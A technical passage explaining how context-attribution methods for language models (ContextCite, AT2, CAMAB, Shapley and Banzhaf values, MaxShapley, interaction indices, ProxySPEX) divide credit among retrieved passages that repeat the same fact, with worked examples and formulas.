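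More decisive ablations gradually remove the confusion. With two decisive ablations, an irrelevant passage has a 1 in 4 chance of being absent from both. With four, it has a 1 in 16 chance of being absent from all of them. Getting four decisive ablations takes an average of 128 ablations when there are five copies and 4,096 when there are ten. Removing passages more often would also help. If each ablation keeps 20 percent of passages, it removes all five copies about a third of the time. But in the two-step example, C and at least one of A and B would then appear together in only 7 percent of ablations, so answers that combine passages would be hard to study. Changing the rate also changes the quantity being estimated, from 1/16 to 0.41 per copy.

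*Kernel Banzhaf*, by Liu, Witter and colleagues, gives a general bound that suggests the weights are also harder to estimate when the weighted sum fits poorly. With enough sampled subsets, the squared error of the estimated values is at most $\varepsilon\gamma$ times the squared size of the true values. Here $\varepsilon$ falls as the sample grows, and $\gamma$ is the ratio of what the weighted sum fails to explain to what it does explain. If $v$ is first shifted so that its average is zero, which doesn't affect the Banzhaf values, $\gamma$ is 0 for a single copy, 0.5 for two and 5.2 for five. In the paper's experiments, which didn't involve language models, sampling each subset along with its complement improved accuracy, but this wouldn't make a run noticeably more likely to include an ablation that removes all five copies.

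Abbas and colleagues also tested whether *ContextCite* scores, computed with 64 ablations per claim, can identify answers from memory. They ran it on one model, where its AUROC was 0.507 (interval 0.413 to 0.605), compared with 0.541 for leave-one-out on the same claims. Random ablations therefore showed no gain over leave-one-out, though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest one.

### What the sparsity penalty adds

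LASSO chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $w_i$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j-b-\sum_i w_i x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

where $y_j$ is the log-odds in ablation $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if that ablation keeps passage $i$ and 0 if not. The last term makes large weights costly. With many fair-coin ablations, the result is simple: each weight moves towards zero by $4\lambda$, and any weight smaller than that becomes exactly zero. The 4 comes from the coin toss's variance of 1/4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which would lower each weight by 0.04 if the fit uses the zeros and ones as they stand.

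The penalty has little effect when a fact has only a few copies. If the fact raises the log-odds by 7 and extra copies add nothing, each of five copies has a weight of 0.44 before the penalty and 0.40 after it. With nine copies, each weight would be 0.03 before the penalty and exactly zero after it, so the fit would discard all nine, even with unlimited ablations.

When two columns of data are identical, LASSO's fit and penalty are the same however the weight is divided between them, so the algorithm may give all the weight to one column and none to the other. This does not necessarily mean that *ContextCite* will credit only one of two identical passages.

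The columns in *ContextCite* record which passages each ablation kept, not the passages' text. Each ablation keeps A with probability one half and independently does the same for its exact duplicate, so their columns agree in only about half of the ablations and are uncorrelated in the long run. By symmetry, LASSO then gives both the same weight. The usual account of how LASSO treats identical columns would apply if every ablation kept or removed the two passages together.

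With 32 ablations, one copy can still get a positive weight while the other gets zero, but for a different reason. Chance correlations between columns are typically around 0.18 in a sample of this size, and small differences in wording or position also affect the log-odds. The penalty tends to keep the passages that happen to fit the sample best and drop the rest. When a single ablation accounts for most of the variation, the passages kept are a few of those missing from that ablation, whether or not they contain the fact. A second run with new coin tosses may select different passages, so a short list of sources from one run can look more definite than the evidence justifies.

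### Predicting ablations from attention

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid running new ablations for each answer. Their method, AT2, uses *attention weights*, numbers that a model computes anyway as it writes. A language model contains hundreds of components called attention heads, and for each new token every head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. Some heads concentrate on the text that the model is about to repeat, while others show no obvious connection to it. AT2 scores passage $i$ as

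$$w_i=\sum_{h}\theta_h\,a_{h,i}$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ expresses how far to trust that head.

AT2 learns $\theta_h$ once for each model. It takes 2,000 training examples, runs 32 fair-coin ablations on each, and adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the passages present correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. In tests on news summaries and question answering, AT2 performed about as well as surrogates that used many ablations for each example.

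For a new answer, AT2 therefore avoids the random variation that comes from 32 coin tosses. Its scores are still additive, so the limits on variance explained also apply to AT2. With two perfect substitutes, no choice of scores can achieve a correlation above 0.82 with the outcome of fair-coin ablations.

How AT2 would divide the credit is less certain, because it uses attention from a single pass over the full context. If the heads AT2 weights most attend equally to A and B, the two get equal scores. If those heads attend only to A, then A gets all the credit, even though B would have served as well. Training discourages the second result, since giving all the credit to one of two substitutes lowers the correlation from 0.82 to 0.58. But training can only choose among existing heads, so it can't make a head attend to B. The published tests don't examine repeated facts separately, so it isn't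 known which result occurs in practice. Uneven scores might help someone who wants to know which copy the model read, but ablations couldn't confirm them.

### Can an adaptive search detect substitutes?

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted sum but treats the choice of ablations as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. In such a problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, both exploring and using what has paid well so far. In the paper's method, CAMAB, the passages are the machines, and the payout of a subset is the average log-probability per token of the original answer given that subset.

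CAMAB starts with a normal distribution around zero for each passage's weight. In every round it draws one value from each passage's current distribution, runs the model on the passages whose values are positive, and updates the distributions. Each passage's score is the average of its final distribution. On questions from HotpotQA, with 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top-scoring sentence lowered the average log-probability by 0.521 for CAMAB, 0.475 for KernelSHAP and 0.429 for *ContextCite*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found *ContextCite* ahead of KernelSHAP, though here only *ContextCite* used log-odds. With 100 runs, KernelSHAP overtook CAMAB when the test removed the top three or five sentences.

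When two passages, A and B, repeat the same fact, the credit CAMAB gives each copy depends on the course of its adaptive search. Once both have clearly positive weights, CAMAB keeps both in nearly every round, so later rounds add little information about either. If it has tried all four combinations of the two equally often, each copy's weight is 1/2, as with fair coins. If it has tried both copies together many times and the other three combinations only once each, the least-squares weights fall to 1/3, even though the passages and the model are the same.

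Pan and colleagues also claim that CAMAB can detect substitutes even though its scores are additive. Their evidence is the correlation between the passages' weights in the final distribution. In a single HotpotQA example, which asks whether two plants are both genera, the weights of two sentences about the same plant had a correlation of +0.18 after 200 rounds, which they interpret as a sign of substitutability.

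The update rule doesn't support this interpretation. If $x_t$ lists the passages kept in round $t$ (with a 1 in front for the constant), $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise and $v_t$ is the payout, the method computes

$$B_t=B_{t-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}x_tx_t^\top,\qquad f_t=f_{t-1}+\frac{v_t}{\sigma^2}x_t$$

The weights are $B_t^{-1}f_t$, and their correlations depend only on $B_t^{-1}$. The payouts appear in $f_t$ but not in $B_t$, so replacing every payout with a random number would leave the correlations unchanged, given the same sequence of subsets.

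Suppose the method tries each of the four combinations of A and B ten times in each of the three games. The matrix $B_t$ is the same whether A and B are substitutes, independent contributors or jointly necessary. In all three games, both weights are about 1/2 and the correlation between them is close to zero.

Payouts do have an indirect influence, because they affect which subsets the method tries next. But CAMAB tends to keep any two passages with clearly positive weights, whatever the relation between them. A positive correlation such as +0.18 means that the data determine the difference between two weights better than their sum, which typically happens when the method keeps the two passages in different rounds. That could have many causes, including chance in the early rounds. Pan and colleagues don't report removing the two sentences separately and then together, which would have tested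 the claim directly. For A and B, such a test compares $v$ with both, with each alone and with neither, and

$$v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

is −1 for substitutes, 0 for independent contributors and +1 for jointly necessary passages. Interaction indices are averages of this quantity over different sets of other passages.

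## How do the Shapley and Banzhaf values divide credit among substitutes?

Linear surrogates fitted to fair-coin ablations give Banzhaf values, and fitting them with KernelSHAP's weighting gives Shapley values. Both values come from *cooperative game theory*, which studies how to divide what a group earns, given what every possible subgroup would earn. Here the group is the set of passages, and a subgroup $S$ earns $v(S)$. Each value is a weighted average of the amount a passage adds to the sets that don't contain it, and the two differ only in the weights.

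### The formulas and their axioms

With $n$ passages, the Shapley value of passage $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

and its Banzhaf value is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

To interpret the Shapley weights, suppose we add the passages one at a time in random order and credit each with the increase in $v$ when we add it. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. These orders are used only in the calculation and are unrelated to the passages' positions in the prompt.

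The Shapley value gives every size of $S$ the same total weight, because a passage is equally likely to arrive in any position. The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight, so the middle sizes, which contain the most sets, get the most total weight. With eight passages, the empty set has a weight of 1/8 in the Shapley value but only 1/128 in the Banzhaf value. This difference matters for substitutes because a copy adds something only to sets that contain no other copy, and most of those sets are small.

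Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, a study of how to value training examples, list four axioms that together determine the Shapley value. In terms of passages, they are:

- *Symmetry*: if two passages add the same amount to every set that contains neither, they get the same score.
- *Efficiency*: the scores sum to the total effect, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- *Dummy player*: a passage that adds the same amount to every set gets exactly that amount. An irrelevant passage adds 0 everywhere, so it gets 0.
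- *Linearity*: if $v$ is the sum of two value functions, each passage's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

Symmetry requires identical copies to get equal credit, and efficiency requires all the shares to sum to the total value. The Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score both satisfy every Shapley axiom except efficiency. Symmetry doesn't guarantee that a copy gets any credit, because the leave-one-out score satisfies it by giving every copy zero.

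Linearity is useful for longer answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its sentences' log-probabilities, so by linearity a passage's scores for the sentences add up to its score for the whole answer.

The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, but if two passages are joined into one document, the document's Banzhaf value equals the sum of the two passages' values. For example, three copies of a fact have a Banzhaf value of 1/4 each. If two of them are joined, the joined document and the remaining copy are two substitutes with a value of 1/2 each, so the joined document has the same value as its two copies had in total. The Shapley value doesn't have this property. The three copies have a Shapley value of 1/3 each, so two of them have 2/3 in total, but the document that joins them gets 1/2.

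### Counting orders and subsets

Three passages can arrive in six orders. In both running examples, $v$ rises from 0 to 1 exactly once in each order, and the passage whose arrival raises it gets all the credit for that order. The third passage is D, which is irrelevant, in the either-or example and C, which identifies the bridge, in the two-step example.

| Arrival order | Either-or: credit goes to | Two-step: credit goes to |
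|---|---|---|
| A, B, third | A | C |
| A, third, B | A | C |
| B, A, third | B | C |
| B, third, A | B | C |
| Third, A, B | A | A |
| Third, B, A | B | B |

In the either-or example, A and B each get the credit in three of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and D has 0. In the two-step example, C gets the credit in four orders and A and B in one each, so C has a Shapley value of 2/3 and A and B have 1/6 each.

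For the Banzhaf value of A, we list the four sets of other passages and note what A adds to each:

| Other passages present | Either-or: A adds | Two-step: A adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |
| B and third | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 |

B has the same averages. C adds 1 in three of its four cases, all except the empty set, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. The Banzhaf values in the two-step example therefore sum to 5/4, more than the total effect of 1.

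With $k$ interchangeable copies and nothing else of relevance, each copy has the scores already familiar from the surrogates, $1/k$ under Shapley and $2^{-(k-1)}$ under Banzhaf. Arrival orders explain the first figure, since the first copy to arrive gets all the credit and each has an equal chance of being first. The totals behave very differently:

| Copies | Shapley, each | Shapley, total | Banzhaf, each | Banzhaf, total |
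|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/16 | 5/16 |

Rescaling the Banzhaf values to sum to 1 would remove the difference in this table, but the two methods would still differ if the answer contained another fact. Suppose the answer gives both the date of the bridge, which five copies state, and its length, which only passage E states. If each fact contributes 1 to $v$, E has a value of 1 under both methods, while the five copies together have 1 under Shapley and 5/16 under Banzhaf. After rescaling, E gets half of the credit under Shapley and 76 percent under Banzhaf, and the five copies share the rest.

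### What a low score can mean

In the two-step example, the model needs the date as much as the name of the bridge, yet C's Shapley value is four times A's. If A were the only source of the date, A and C would each get 1/2. Adding B takes credit from A, as expected, but part of that credit goes to C.

More copies of the date increase this shift. With $k$ copies, C gets no credit only if it arrives before all of them, so its Shapley value is $k/(k+1)$, and the copies divide the remaining $1/(k+1)$. With five copies, C gets 5/6 and each copy gets 1/30, although any one of them would complete the answer once C is present. Efficiency keeps the sum of all the scores at 1, but the credit for each step of the reasoning still changes with the number of copies. The Banzhaf values with five copies are 31/32 for C and 1/32 for each copy.

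A passage can also score 1/6 because its evidence is weak. In a second game, A and B each raise $v$ by 1/6 and C raises it by 2/3, regardless of what else is present. The Shapley values are 1/6 each for A and B and 2/3 for C, the same as in the two-step example. But when B is absent and C is present, removing A lowers $v$ by 1 in the two-step example and by only 1/6 in the second game.

The Banzhaf values do differ here, since in the second game they are also 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. When passages contribute independently, their Banzhaf values always sum to the total effect, so a sum of 5/4 instead of 1 shows that some passages interact. This check doesn't detect the interaction between two simple substitutes, because their Banzhaf values sum to 1.

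Relevance cutoffs can therefore discard passages that matter. Randl and colleagues use estimated Shapley values to measure whether the generator relies on the documents that the retriever ranked highest. For this measure, they count a document as relevant if its share of the positive credit is more than 1.5 divided by the number of documents, which is 0.15 for ten documents. If seven of the ten were interchangeable copies, each would get 1/7, or about 0.143, and none would count as relevant. In a two-step question with three copies of the date, each copy would get 1/12 and C would get 3/4, so only C would pass. By this measure, the generator would have used only C, which doesn't contain the answer.

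Such scores are usually estimates as well. For ten documents, Randl and colleagues run 100 of the 1,024 possible ablations. They then average 200 KernelSHAP fits, each to a different sample of those 100, which came closer to the exact Shapley values than a single fit did. They also leave out a KernelSHAP step that assumes independent inputs, because retrieved documents often overlap. Symmetry guarantees that exact duplicates get equal scores when all the ablations are used, but with only some of them, duplicates can get different scores by chance.

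### Is equal division the right answer?

The case for equal division is that A and B add the same amount to every set, so $v$ contains no reason to prefer either copy. Favouring one would be arbitrary without other information, such as which was published first or which the model attended to more.

Efficiency is useful when there is a fixed sum to divide. *MaxShapley* proposes dividing a budget in proportion to its scores, and the money could come from subscriptions or the search company's advertising revenue. If five newspapers supplied the same fact and any one of them would have been enough, paying each a fifth of that fact's share is easy to defend. Wang and Jia point out that many other uses, such as finding bad training data, need only a ranking, so the scores don't have to sum to the total.

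The objection to equal division is that it hides the fact that each passage is sufficient on its own. In the either-or example, A adds 1 when B is absent and 0 when B is present. Its score of 1/2 is the average of these, though A never adds 1/2 in either case.

The score also depends on what else the retriever returned. If a search finds three more copies, A's Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/5, although A, the question and the answer are unchanged. This is reasonable for dividing payment among the newspapers, since more of them could have supplied the fact. But someone judging whether A is good evidence would wrongly take the lower score to mean that A had become weaker. Equal shares don't show whether A was needed or would have been enough on its own.

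### Substitutes of unequal quality

Real substitutes are seldom perfectly interchangeable. One passage might give the exact opening date of the bridge, another only the year, and a third might say that it opened "between the wars". *MaxShapley* handles such cases with a value function that is simple enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into *key points*, which are the separate pieces of information behind it.
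2. The model gives each pair of source and key point a *support score* from 0 to 1. On the scale in its prompt, 0.3 means minimal support, 0.7 substantial support and 1 complete support.
3. The value of a set of sources, for one key point, is the highest support score in the set. The value for the whole answer is a weighted sum over the key points.
4. By linearity, the method calculates Shapley values for each key point separately and adds them up.

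With $s_{ij}$ for the support that source $i$ gives key point $j$, and $w_j$ for the key point's weight, the value function is

$$U(S)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in S}s_{ij}$$

Suppose three passages support a key point with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The best score present determines the value, so we can treat the range from 0 to 0.9 as a stack of small either-or games. At any level, the passages that reach it are perfect substitutes, and they share the credit for that level equally:

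- All three passages reach the levels from 0 to 0.2. Each gets 0.2/3, or about 0.067.
- Two passages reach the levels from 0.2 to 0.8. Each gets 0.6/2, or 0.3.
- Only the best passage reaches the levels from 0.8 to 0.9, so it gets the whole 0.1.

The Shapley values are therefore about 0.467, 0.367 and 0.067, which sum to 0.9. In general, if the scores in rising order are $s_1\le\dots\le s_m$ and $s_0=0$, the passage in position $r$ gets

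$$\phi_r=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\frac{s_\ell-s_{\ell-1}}{m-\ell+1}$$

A computer can sort the scores once and calculate all the values in a single pass, without going through subsets. The same stack of games also gives the Banzhaf values:

| Support score | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.467 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

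The Shapley division is attractive because a small difference in support between the two best passages leads to an equally small difference in credit, whereas leave-one-out gives all the credit to the best. It also prevents many weak passages from outweighing a strong one. If ten passages scored 0.2 each and one scored 0.9, the ten would together receive less than 0.2, and the strong passage would keep about 0.72.

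*MaxShapley* also treats the two-step example differently from ablation. It would probably split the reasoning behind "1931" into two key points: that the longest bridge is the Pellin Bridge, and that the Pellin Bridge opened in 1931. With equal weights, C gets 1/2 for the first point, and A and B get 1/4 each for the second. Further copies of the date would share the second half with A and B, leaving C's score unchanged. This seems fairer than a Shapley value based on ablation, where extra copies move credit to C. The drawback is that the value function gives A alone half of the total value, although A alone doesn't answer the question.

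The result also depends on how the first step splits the answer. If the model lists the date twice in slightly different words, the date gets double weight, so the method includes a step that removes repeated key points. Leaving out that step improved agreement with human labels from 0.76 to 0.89 on one set of questions and slightly worsened it on two others.

### How well does MaxShapley work?

The evaluation used questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require information from more than one Wikipedia text, and from MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. Two annotators relabelled the relevant sources for 100 HotpotQA questions, 100 MuSiQue questions and 95 MS MARCO questions, each with six candidate sources. They agreed on 85 to 92 percent of the labels before discussing the rest.

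The reference method, FullShapley, calculates exact Shapley values from graded answers, much as Ye and Yoganarasimhan did with summaries. For six sources, it has to cover 64 subsets. With two key points, *MaxShapley* uses 12 support scores instead, without generating another answer.

*MaxShapley* achieved a Jaccard index of 0.88 on MuSiQue with the small model GPT-4.1 nano, using 5.4 percent of FullShapley's tokens. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as *MaxShapley* for similar quality. The *Jaccard index* here compares the sources that people labelled relevant with the same number of top-scoring sources. It is the number of sources in both groups divided by the number in either, so 1 means perfect agreement. *MaxShapley*'s rankings also correlated strongly with FullShapley's on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and moderately on MS MARCO.

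These are good results for finding relevant sources with little computation, but they are weak evidence of how well credit is divided between substitutes. If A and B are both labelled relevant, the Jaccard index is the same whether they get 0.5 each or 0.9 and 0.1, as long as both rank above the irrelevant sources. Two of the three sets come from Wikipedia, where Cho and Lee found few repeated facts, so substitutes were probably uncommon in the test. Performance also fell on questions with more steps. On the full MuSiQue set of 2,417 answerable questions, some of which need up to five steps, the average index was only somewhat above 0.70.

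*MaxShapley* divides credit by how much each source supports the answer, not by how much the model relied on that source. It uses the question, the answer and the sources, without running ablations on the model that wrote the answer. In the either-or example, A and B would each get half the credit even if the model had answered from memory.

The Shapley formula only divides whatever $v$ measures, so using it doesn't by itself make a score a measure of reliance. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to single tokens of the context. Its value function takes the context tokens in $S$ whose preceding text most resembles the answer so far, and checks whether a weighted vote among them would predict the answer's next token. This method also avoids running the answering model with parts of the context removed.

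### What noise does to each value

The shares calculated so far assume exact values of $v$. When a language model grades the answers, a small change in wording can change the grade a lot. *MaxShapley* gives an example in which two answers both correctly stated, in nearly the same words, that a writer was a memoirist. The judge gave one answer 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs, so averaging repeated grades wouldn't have corrected the difference. The second answer came from a context with one extra, irrelevant source, which therefore seemed to add 0.7.

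With eight passages, an error of 0.7 in the value of the full context changes every leave-one-out score by 0.7, every Shapley value by 0.09 and every Banzhaf value by 0.005. An error of the same size in $v(\{A\})$ changes A's Shapley and Banzhaf values by the same amounts. The Banzhaf value is less sensitive to these errors because it weights all subsets equally.

Wang and Jia turn this into a general result. Their *safety margin* is the smallest total error in $v$ that could reverse the order of two items, provided that one is better than the other by at least $\tau$ on average at every subset size. They measure the total error as the square root of the summed squared errors over all subsets. The margins are

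$$\text{leave-one-out: }\tau,\qquad \text{Shapley: }\frac{\tau(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}},\qquad \text{Banzhaf: }\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$$

For eight items, the margins are $\tau$ for leave-one-out, $4.4\tau$ for the Shapley value and $8\tau$ for the Banzhaf value. For twenty, they are $\tau$, $13\tau$ and $512\tau$. No other semivalue (any score that satisfies the axioms apart from efficiency) has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

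In one experiment, researchers valued 20 training images five times, changing only the random seed used to train the image classifier. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. But a more stable ranking isn't always more useful. When the researchers used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, Banzhaf did better than Shapley on eight, tied on one and did worse on four.

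The theorem also doesn't cover redundant passages. In the either-or example, it requires A to be better than the irrelevant D at every subset size. A is better when B is absent, but replacing A with D changes nothing when B is present. The requirement fails for any number of copies, because the largest subset without A and D always contains another copy.

Suppose there are eight passages, and we measure $v$ once for every subset, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. The measured difference between a copy's score and an irrelevant passage's score then has a standard deviation of 0.064 under Shapley and 0.035 under Banzhaf. The table shows the true difference divided by these standard deviations, so a higher number means a more reliable ranking.

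| Copies | True difference, Shapley | True difference, Banzhaf | Difference relative to noise, Shapley | Difference relative to noise, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Banzhaf is more reliable for two or three copies and Shapley for four or more. With five copies, noise would rank a given irrelevant passage above a given copy about 4 percent of the time under Banzhaf and 0.1 percent under Shapley. Banzhaf scores are less noisy, but they shrink faster as copies are added. This is because most of the evidence that a copy matters comes from small sets that contain no other copy, and Banzhaf gives those sets little weight. Under leave-one-out, a copy and an irrelevant passage have the same true score, so their order would be random.

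The low weight on small sets also has a practical advantage. One can estimate Banzhaf values by sampling subsets from a single distribution and, for each passage, subtracting the average of $v$ over the subsets without it from the average over those with it. Each ablation then contributes to every passage's score. Wang and Jia prove that this method works for no other semivalue. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to $v$, their regression method usually recovered the Banzhaf values more accurately than this subtraction, but it had no advantage when the noise was high. Their experiment doesn't help to choose between Banzhaf and Shapley, because they compared only ways of estimating Banzhaf values.

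If $v$ is the log-probability of a fixed answer, random noise matters less, because a repeated run gives nearly the same number. The scale still has to be chosen, and two studies of training data disagree about how much that choice matters. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) found Banzhaf rankings the most stable when the measure of performance changed. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found them very stable under changes in how $v$ treats small sets, but about as unstable as Shapley rankings when an increasing function was applied to $v$. Switching from log-probability to log-odds applies such a function. Exact substitutes get equal scores on every scale, but the switch can change how they rank against the other passages.

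## What can be reported when either passage would have sufficed?

A report can state that either A or B would have been enough, instead of dividing the credit between them. Interaction indices give each pair of passages a number, which is negative when the two can replace each other. Set-based explanations list the groups of passages that are enough to keep the answer and the groups whose removal would lose it. Theories of causation offer a third option, since lawyers and philosophers have long debated similar cases, such as fires with two sufficient causes and elections won by more votes than necessary.

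### Interaction indices

When a set $S$ of other passages is also in the context, the *interaction* of A and B is

$$\Delta_{AB}(S)=v(S\cup\{A,B\})-v(S\cup\{A\})-v(S\cup\{B\})+v(S)$$

When $S$ is empty, this is the earlier test, which gives −1 for substitutes and +1 for jointly necessary passages. It measures how much adding A to the context changes B's added value. In the either-or example, it is −1 whether or not D is present.

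In the two-step example, the interaction of each pair depends on whether the third passage is there:

| Pair | Third passage absent | Third passage present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Without C, A and B show no interaction because neither yields the answer. With B present, A and C show none because B can replace A. An *interaction index* avoids relying on one context by averaging over all sets $S$, and its Banzhaf and Shapley versions weight the sets as the Banzhaf and Shapley values do. With three passages the two versions agree, and the averages have the expected signs. A and B are perfect substitutes whenever C is present, so their average of −1/2 doesn't mean that they are only partial substitutes.

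The sign convention varies between papers. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues, 2026) measures overlap between retrievers with a related quantity whose positive values indicate redundancy.

The index also weakens as a fact gains more copies. Suppose $k$ passages each suffice. For any two of them, the interaction is −1 if $S$ contains none of the other $k-2$ copies and 0 if it contains at least one. A fraction $2^{-(k-2)}$ of all sets contain none, which gives the Banzhaf index. For the Shapley index, treat the pair as a single item in a random order of arrival, with $S$ as everything that arrives earlier. The pair arrives before the other $k-2$ copies with probability $1/(k-1)$. So

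$$I^{\text{Shapley}}_{AB}=-\frac{1}{k-1},\qquad I^{\text{Banzhaf}}_{AB}=-2^{-(k-2)}$$

| Copies | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Variance explained by passages and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 100% |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 86% |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 48% |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.004 | 5% |

The last column shows how well a surrogate could predict the results of fair-coin ablations if it had a weight for every pair of passages as well as for every passage. Adding the pair weights makes the fit exact when there are two copies of the fact, but improves it little when there are ten.

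One could instead calculate the interaction of the whole group by summing the values of all its subsets with alternating signs. For $k$ substitutes, the result is 1 when $k$ is odd and −1 when $k$ is even, so it doesn't shrink as $k$ grows. However, three jointly necessary passages also get +1, the same as three substitutes, and only the pairs within the group distinguish the two cases. Noise also accumulates, because a group of five involves 32 values of $v$. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of the total has a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is larger than the interaction itself.

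### Can an interaction index detect redundancy in practice?

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this on *typed decision models*, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. In one example, a model assigned a Portuguese request for calendar notifications to the right kind of calendar action with probability 0.9999, and removing any single word did not change its decision.

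To create cases with a known answer, Brom inserted five invented words into a model's training data. One word determined a label by itself, either of two interchangeable words was enough for a second label, and the last two determined a third label only together. The retrained model handled the interchangeable words as redundant evidence in every test item. It also learned the other two rules accurately, but its probabilities had the intended pattern in only 35 to 38 percent of items for the single word and 3 to 6 percent for the combination, so only the redundant pair gives a valid test.

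On that pair, the Shapley interaction index identified the type of evidence with a macro F1 of 0.901, even though the model's probabilities were rounded to two decimals. Macro F1 combines, for each type, the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found, then averages over the types, so a perfect score is 1. Interactions measured without any other words present scored only 0.632, even with unrounded probabilities, which suggests that averaging over many contexts helps.

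A shortcut compares the effect of removing a word from the full text with the word's effect when it is the only one present. If removing it has the smaller effect, the word is probably redundant. This method scored 0.773 and takes 18 runs for eight words instead of 256. It would fail on the two-step example, because A has an effect of 0 both when removed and when alone.

Brom divided each text into at most eight parts, which were words or short spans rather than passages, and each planted fact had only two copies. The test is encouraging for pairs of passages, but it doesn't show that the index would work when five or ten passages repeat a fact.

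### Searching for larger interactions

With 20 passages there are 190 pairs but more than a million possible groups. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, search for the important groups without calculating every one:

1. Run the model on random subsets of the context, each equally likely.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the results. These are a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can represent an either-or rule directly: if A is present, predict 1, and if not, check for B.
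3. Convert the trees into a list of *Fourier coefficients*, one for each group $T$, and keep only the largest.
4. If it improves predictions, fit the remaining coefficients to the original results again.

The coefficient of a group is

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

and multiplying it by $(-2)^{|T|}$ gives the group's Banzhaf interaction. In the either-or example, $F(\{A,B\})$ is −1/4, and multiplying by 4 gives −1.

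The method assumes that important large groups contain important smaller ones. Butler and colleagues checked this on movie reviews and image captions. For the groups with the largest coefficients, more than 80 percent of the groups formed by leaving out one member also had large coefficients. In theory, repeated facts fit the assumption perfectly, because with $k$ copies every non-empty group of copies has the same coefficient, $-2^{-k}$. But five copies then produce 31 coefficients, each only 1/32 in magnitude, so a report would have to combine many small numbers to convey one simple fact.

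Across four datasets, *ProxySPEX* predicted the effect of new ablations roughly 15 to 25 percent better than a linear surrogate. It also needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method by many of the same researchers. One dataset was HotpotQA, with 64 to 128 sentences per question, but none of the four tested repeated facts separately. The paper's examples of redundancy are near-identical training images.

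The largest sample used was $8n\log_2 n$ ablations, or about 5,300 for 100 sentences. If a fact appeared five times, an average of 166 of these ablations would remove every copy, which should be enough to learn the rule. If it appeared ten times, only about five would. For eight passages the same formula gives 192 ablations, so it makes more sense to run all 256 possible ones.

The fitted surrogate can also predict which set of, say, three passages would change the output most if removed together, without running the language model again. This is close to a search for a blocking set.

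### Sets that keep or lose the answer

A *minimal sufficient set* is a group of passages that preserves the answer when all other passages are removed, but fails to do so if any member is also removed. A *minimal blocking set* is a group of passages whose removal loses the answer, although removing only some of them does not.

| | Either-or | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A}, {B} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
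| Minimal blocking sets | {A, B} | {C}, {A, B} |

A set is minimal if no passage can be left out of it, whatever its size. In the two-step example, {A, B} is minimal even though {C} is smaller, because removing only A or only B doesn't lose the answer.

If adding a passage never hurts the answer, the list of minimal sufficient sets determines the list of minimal blocking sets, and vice versa. Removing a group of passages blocks the answer exactly when the group includes at least one member of every sufficient set, since otherwise a whole sufficient set would remain. When evidence is repeated, the list of blocking sets is shorter. If an answer contains three facts, and each appears in five passages that state neither of the others, there are 125 minimal sufficient sets, one for every way of choosing a source for each fact. There are only three minimal blocking sets, each consisting of the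 five passages that state one of the facts.

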